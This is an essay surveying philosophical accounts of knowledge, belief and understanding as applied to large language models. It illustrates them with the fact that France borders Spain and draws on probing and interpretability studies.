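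*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to the world if this is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything. Reference would provide a standard of correctness. The connection between a "France" feature and a "Paris" feature can be true only if the first is about France and the second is about Paris, though a true connection can still be a lucky guess.

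## Does such structure amount to knowledge?

Someone who merely guesses that France borders Spain is right but does not know that it does. Philosophers disagree about what the guess lacks, and testing their different answers on language models requires different experiments. Current models usually answer correctly when asked whether France borders Spain. Whether they know the answer depends on how they arrive at it and on whether they still answer correctly when the wording, the evidence or the related facts change.

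### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, a person knows that France borders Spain if it is true, they believe it, and they have a justification for believing it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies the last two conditions to models. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. A high probability for the sentence alone is not enough, since most models give fairly high probabilities to any grammatical sentence. A justification can be a training document that states the fact, or reasoning that leads to it.

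They tried this on Llama 3 8B with the statement "platypuses are mammals". When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model defined mammals, listed the mammalian features that platypuses have, and added that they lack some others. The steps were correct, so by this definition the model knew the fact. But a model can write a good explanation that had no influence on its answer. A stricter experiment would change a step, for example by replacing "the Pyrenees" with "the English Channel" in the model's reasoning about France and Spain, and check whether the answer changes.

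In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example that Fierro and colleagues use, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. John has a good reason for his belief, but the belief is true only by luck.

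Suppose a usually reliable encyclopaedia wrongly describes Andorra, a small independent state between France and Spain, as a Spanish province, and doesn't mention that France and Spain share a border elsewhere. A reader who concludes from this page that France borders Spain is right, but for a false reason. If a model gives the same answer with the page in its prompt, researchers can correct the error about Andorra and check whether the model's answer changes.

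A model might answer correctly about a fact learned in training for a false reason, such as the rule of thumb that large countries in the same region share a border. This rule gives the right answer for France and Spain but the wrong one for France and Poland. Correct answers alone can't rule out that the model used such a rule. To check, researchers would have to find the features behind the answer and change them, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features that a model used to get from Dallas to Austin.

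Virtue theorists respond to Gettier by requiring that a belief be true because the person aimed at the truth competently. Linda Zagzebski imagines a judge who follows a faultless procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man, but not because of any skill on the judge's part. For models, Fierro and colleagues suggest testing whether an answer comes from factual recall or guessing, and probing whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training text.

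### Reliable processes

Reliabilists think a belief can be justified even if the believer has no reasons for it. In the version of reliabilism Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. A model that reliably answers questions about borders could then know that France borders Spain, even if it could not give reasons for believing so.

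The world's roughly 195 countries form about 18,900 pairs, of which only a little over 300 share a land border. A program that always answered "no" when asked whether two countries share a land border would therefore be right more than 98% of the time. A useful test would measure how often the model's "yes" answers are correct, and would include many pairs of countries that are close together but do not touch.

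It is also unclear which process to test for reliability. A model may be very reliable on famous European countries, less so on borders in general, and less still on all the facts it can recall. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Interpretability could help by defining a process by its mechanism instead of its topic, for example by grouping all the answers that depend on one set of features. But the same mechanism can produce both true and false answers. Cheang and colleagues found that recalling a wrong association looks much like recalling a fact, so recall is only as reliable as the associations the model has learned.

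### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick's tracking account of knowledge replaces justification with two conditions. Someone who knows that France borders Spain would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick for justified true belief, although he is best known for this alternative. Their five definitions of knowledge include neither tracking nor reliabilism.

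To test the first condition, we can imagine that Catalonia, Aragon, Navarre and the Basque Country had long formed a separate state. Spain would have no border with France, atlases would show this, and a model trained on text from that world would presumably answer "no" when asked whether the two countries share a border. Researchers could check this prediction by training small models on two sets of text that differ only in where the border runs. If the region became independent tomorrow, a model that had already been trained would still give its old answer, but so would a person without access to news.

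The second condition is more of a problem. GPT-J almost always stopped giving the true answer when a prompt had twice stated a false one, although a linear map could often still recover the true answer from the activation for the subject. The model therefore failed to track the truth if its belief is what it outputs, but did better if its belief is what the activation contains.

Weaker disturbances can affect models too. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models different kinds of evidence and measured their confidence and accuracy. Both were high when the evidence was true and relevant. With conflicting evidence, the responses were inconsistent, and with irrelevant evidence, both confidence and accuracy fell. Irrelevant evidence E should leave the probability of a hypothesis H unchanged:

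P(H | E) = P(H).

Reading a paragraph about the history of cheese should not make anyone less sure that France borders Spain. If a model's answer depends on irrelevant text like this, the answer is closer to a lucky guess than the model's accuracy under good conditions suggests.

### Knowing as being able to answer and act

J. L. Austin connected knowledge with the ability to make other correct and relevant statements. Someone who knows that France borders Spain should be able to say that Spain borders France, that France is not an island, and that you can drive from Paris to Madrid without entering a third country. In Fierro and colleagues' version, the model must be likely to be right about the relevant consequences, but not necessarily all of them.

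Crispin Sartwell's definition is much stricter. It treats knowledge as true belief, without justification, but counts something as a belief only if it fits into a coherent system. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that, to know a statement, a model must believe everything that follows logically from it and nothing that contradicts it. Llama 3 failed this test on platypuses. Its answers included that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By Austin's definition it still knew that they are mammals, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. Few people would pass Sartwell's test on this reading either, since every statement has infinitely many logical consequences.

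*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) turns the idea of related facts into a measurement. It distinguishes a structured state, in which the model has a fact together with its surroundings, from an unstructured one, and compares the probabilities of the two after the model has answered questions about neighbouring facts. As an illustration, suppose a model in the structured state gets each related question right 90% of the time, a model in the unstructured state gets it right 60% of the time, and the answers are independent. Five correct answers then multiply the odds in favour of structure by

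(0.9 / 0.6)⁵ ≈ 7.6.

If one of the five answers is wrong, the factor is only (0.9 / 0.6)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 1.3, so a single mistake about Spain's neighbours would cancel most of the evidence from the other four.

Answering questions is only one way to use a fact. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they will do. The models made decisions about screening for kidney disease, played Werewolf (a game in which players hide their roles), and forecast the results of social science experiments. The models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. In a similar test for geography, a model would state how likely it is that two countries share a border, then plan a journey between them in response to a prompt that doesn't mention borders.

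A model would not pass such a test just because a map can be decoded from its activations. Lepori and colleagues found that models could form an accurate layout of a grid from a prompt and still fail to use it in a new task. On this account, such a model lacks the knowledge even though it has the structure.

### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement. It includes Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and cannot be defined through belief or justification. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model knows something if it is in a "knowledge bank", a component that holds the model's knowledge, but they don't know of anyone who has found one.

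| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic, not definable (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions (Austin) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

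When asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

These figures come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The wording of the questions probably also affected the results. The one about Sartwell's definition left out the demand for coherence, and the one about Austin's included the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal.

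Researchers mostly test models for knowledge by a standard that none of these definitions supports. Many count a fact as known if the model completes one sentence about it correctly. But as Fierro and colleagues point out, a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and give "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

### Does a model have beliefs?

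Most of these accounts assume that the knower has beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet people form true beliefs in some areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise distinguish true statements from false ones because this improves its predictions.

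They look for an internal representation of truth, which would mark a statement as true or false, or as more or less likely, and help determine the output. They set four conditions for calling it belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A representation is accurate if it marks mostly true statements as true, on questions the model ought to get right. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones can test this, but probes for latitude cannot, because a latitude does not mark any statement as true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy for true-false probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other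 negated sentences.

A probe that only detected words that often occur together would fail in this way, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" appear in both sentences. The model's answers about famous places are accurate, and so are many of the linear maps from countries to capitals. These results show that the model can find the right answer, but they don't show that it marks statements about places as true or false.

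A probe's accuracy is also poor evidence on its own that it detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. The probe might instead detect whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is easy to verify online. The difference would show up on disputed questions, but those can't be used to measure accuracy because people don't agree on the answers.

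Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. It should mark "France borders Spain" and "Spain borders France" the same way, and "France does not border Spain" the opposite way. It should also cover combinations such as "France borders Spain and Spain borders Portugal". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should assign probability 1 to the claim that it is either even or odd.

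A coherent representation can still be false. If a model swapped Spain and Portugal in everything it represented, its statements about borders would be consistent with each other, but it would wrongly conclude that France borders Portugal. The geographical evidence for coherence is mixed. Models recall well-known facts in both directions fairly well, but often fail to reverse newly learned ones. The transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan had an impossible street map. None of these experiments measured a representation of truth.

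Uniformity requires the same method of reading out beliefs to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the directions for latitude and longitude carried over well from one kind of place to another, but Barenholtz found that probes failed on continents left out of their training. Geography therefore meets the uniformity condition less well than it meets the others.

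This may partly reflect the methods. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers when statements were more complex, perhaps because the model evaluates "A" and "B" before "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated method of reading out beliefs if it worked for many subjects.

The evidence is strongest that the model uses its representations. Swapping the features for one place with those for another usually changed the answers to match, so the model uses its representation of which place a question is about. But a belief that France borders Spain should influence more than answers about borders. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation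 as a belief.

It is hard to test whether a model uses what it represents, because its behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. A model trying to deceive someone about the route to Madrid needs to represent the border as accurately as one trying to help, but the two will give different directions. No published experiment seems to have changed a model's representation of a particular border and checked the effect on such a task.

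### Hinton's view of understanding

In Hinton's view, searching for a separate mark of truth would miss where the knowledge is. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he contrasts a picture of the mind as storing sentences in a symbolic language and applying rules to them with one in which there are no such stored sentences and large patterns of activity, or vectors, interact. According to Stellar Moments' *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, a summary of his views, all of a model's knowledge is in how it converts words into features and how those features should interact.

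Hinton compares words to building blocks that have thousands of dimensions and can change shape. Each has "hands" that fit the hands of certain other words, and understanding a sentence means adjusting the blocks until their hands connect. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as concluding, "That structure is understanding." On this view, a model understands "France borders Spain" by forming features for France, Spain and the relation between them, such that the features fit together and lead to appropriate predictions.

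The strongest argument for this view is that there is little else understanding could be. If people also store what they know as connections between neurons rather than as sentences, a critic can't dismiss a model just because its knowledge consists of weights. The critic has to name something else that people have and the model lacks. Hinton's family-tree network supports the view on a small scale, because the features it learned let it complete facts it had never seen.

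Features can fit together just as well in a false sentence as in a true one. Hinton accepts this and compares models' invented details to John Dean's testimony about the Watergate scandal. Dean was trying to tell the truth but described meetings that never happened. In both cases, the process that produces memories also produces errors. If understanding is the fitting together of features, a model can understand "France borders Portugal" as well as "France borders Spain", so understanding in this sense is not enough for knowledge.

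Hinton is right that models do not store strings of words, in the sense that their weights contain no text. But Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that models can recite passages of their training data word for word. Interactions between features can therefore encode a specific passage as well as a general structure.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco

Beckmann and Queloz also hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, but they distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if one feature unites the many ways something can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for names, descriptions and pictures of the bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it has learned how things happen to be related, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It has principled understanding if it has found a rule that many facts follow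 from.

To explain how weights can hold a fact, they describe an idealised MLP in which each feature has its own neuron. The features "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together activate a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight connects this neuron to a feature for "in San Francisco". If the neuron's activity is *a*, the MLP might add

a × (0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss")

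to the residual stream. With an activity of 5, the three features receive strengths of 4.5, 5 and 4, so a single neuron recalls three facts. As in an associative memory, a matrix can do the same when the features are directions instead of single neurons.

A neuron for "France" could similarly add a feature for each neighbour, such as "borders Spain" and "borders Belgium". Beckmann and Queloz would treat these learned links as part of the model's picture of the world, not just as likely sequences of words, because they join features that already represent the countries. This is a good reason to distinguish them from a table of word pairs, since the links work for any text that activates the "France" feature, including descriptions that never name the country.

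However, a weight of 0.9 works the same way whether the fact is true or false. Beckmann and Queloz say that understanding depends on connections that exist in the world, so a link from the bridge to Los Angeles would not count. On this view, the difference between understanding and error lies outside the model, so researchers can't identify knowledge by examining the weights alone. People have a similar problem, since their true and false beliefs can feel the same.

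Principled understanding is harder to find in geography than in arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of it is a small transformer trained on addition in which the numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. The model first memorised the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to solve new examples almost perfectly because it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. Borders depend on wars, treaties and rivers, so no comparably short rule determines which countries share one. But a model with a principled grasp of borders should at least apply the rule that if one country borders another, the second also borders the first. Models often fail to do this for facts they have just learned.

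Beckmann and Queloz qualify such examples by noting that models often use several mechanisms at once, which vary greatly in quality. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while the name promotes basketball and suppresses other answers. Similarly, a stored link, a representation of the countries as close, and a familiar phrase could together produce "France borders Spain".

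A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues suggests that recalling facts may depend on less general mechanisms than reasoning does. They measured how much small changes to different weights increased a model's average error over many texts. Changes to weights the model uses for many texts have large effects on this average, while changes to weights it needs only for a few special cases have small ones. Removing the components with small effects suppressed word-for-word recitation and the ability to answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a supplied text. If this holds for facts about borders, a model may store many of them more like memorised passages than like parts of a shared map.

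Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models can have understanding but do not deserve the trust people normally place in someone who understands. A model that has a sound mechanism may still rely on a shallow one. In tests of logic, for example, models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, although researchers had found a mechanism that processed the logical form correctly. People make such mistakes too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also notice a misleading shortcut and look for a simpler principle behind it.

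### Access to reasons

Internalists hold that a knower must have access to the reasons for a belief. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models approximate what reliabilists call justification, but argues that only reflective justification produces knowledge. This requires a person to understand why a statement counts as true, or at least to consistently assess the reliability of its sources. According to Hila, models do neither and only pass on information that others have already justified.

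An example shows the appeal of this view. Someone with no memory of studying geography might find that correct answers about borders pop into their head. If a stranger told them that France does not border Spain, they would have no way to decide who was right. They could be perfectly reliable and still seem to lack something that a person with an atlas has.

Models may not lack this entirely. They can explain that the Pyrenees form the border, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a model answers more questions correctly when it first states related facts. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a plausible justification need not match the process that produced the decision. The features for known and unknown entities respond only to whether an entity is familiar, so they are also a poor substitute for assessing sources. To meet Hila's standard, a model would have to represent where its answer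 came from and adjust its confidence when it learned that the source was unreliable.

The standard may also exclude much ordinary human knowledge. Most adults can't say where they learned that France borders Spain. Some could defend the belief by pointing to maps or schools, but a six-year-old who learned it from a parent probably could not. Most people would still say that the child knows it.

### Knowledge in the practices around a model

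In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) think that the usual comparison between people and models is unfair. It includes the human's body, history, colleagues, instruments and institutions, but leaves out the people who prompt the model, check its output and decide what to do with it. Scientists also rely on more than their own minds to produce knowledge, including records, instruments, criticism and shared methods that expose mistakes.

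The border between France and Spain, which exists because of treaties, illustrates Cabitza and Colombo's view. People know where it runs because surveyors measured it, mapmakers drew it, and others could correct their errors. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember as a person does, yet both can be indispensable to such work. They would ask what task people have given the model, who checks the result, and who is responsible for it.

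They do not conclude that the model knows anything. In their view, it produces plausible text by reusing patterns from human writing, while understanding and responsibility belong to the wider practice in which people use it. For example, a map agency could produce knowledge by using a model to draft lists of neighbouring countries and checking each list against official records, even if the model had no beliefs.

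This explains how a system without beliefs can contribute to knowledge, but the model's internal structure still matters. Suppose two models draft equally good lists for today's countries, one using separate links and the other using a coherent map that it can update. When a country splits in two, the second model may correct all the affected lists, while the first corrects only those mentioned in the news. The agency would need different checks for each model, so it has good reason to find out which kind it has.

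### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to separate the two is to ask who would still disagree after every relevant experiment had been done. Hila and a reliabilist could agree that a model answers questions about borders with 99% accuracy, that its explanations play no part in its answers, and that it does not assess its sources. They would still disagree about whether it knows that France borders Spain. That dispute is about what "knowledge" should mean, so further measurement of the model would not settle it.

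Hinton disagrees with Beckmann and Queloz partly about facts. All three think understanding lies in connections between features, but Hinton treats interacting features as the way models work in general, whereas Beckmann and Queloz expect models to rely on shallow shortcuts and memorised text as well. Researchers could estimate how much each mechanism contributes by removing them one at a time and counting how many questions about borders the model still answers correctly.

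Cabitza and Colombo's dispute with Hinton is partly about the meaning of "understanding" and partly about what models do. They reserve the word for beings that live in a world and can be responsible for what they say. Hinton does not, and experiments on features can't show which use is right. But Cabitza and Colombo also describe models as reusing patterns of writing. If those patterns concern only how people write, a model's answers should follow common mistakes in the text more closely than the facts. Williams's proposed experiments on capitals would test this.

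Everyday language makes it harder to separate these questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, observe that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the system as a speaker with intentions. They recommend separating what a system does from the capacities behind it, and describing each capacity using the evidence for it. Researchers could replace the claim that a model knows that France borders Spain with a report of how often it gives this answer across different wordings, whether it also lists France among Spain's neighbours, whether it keeps the answer when a prompt contradicts it, and which features change the answer when altered. A reliabilist and an internalist could both accept this report but apply the word "know" differently.
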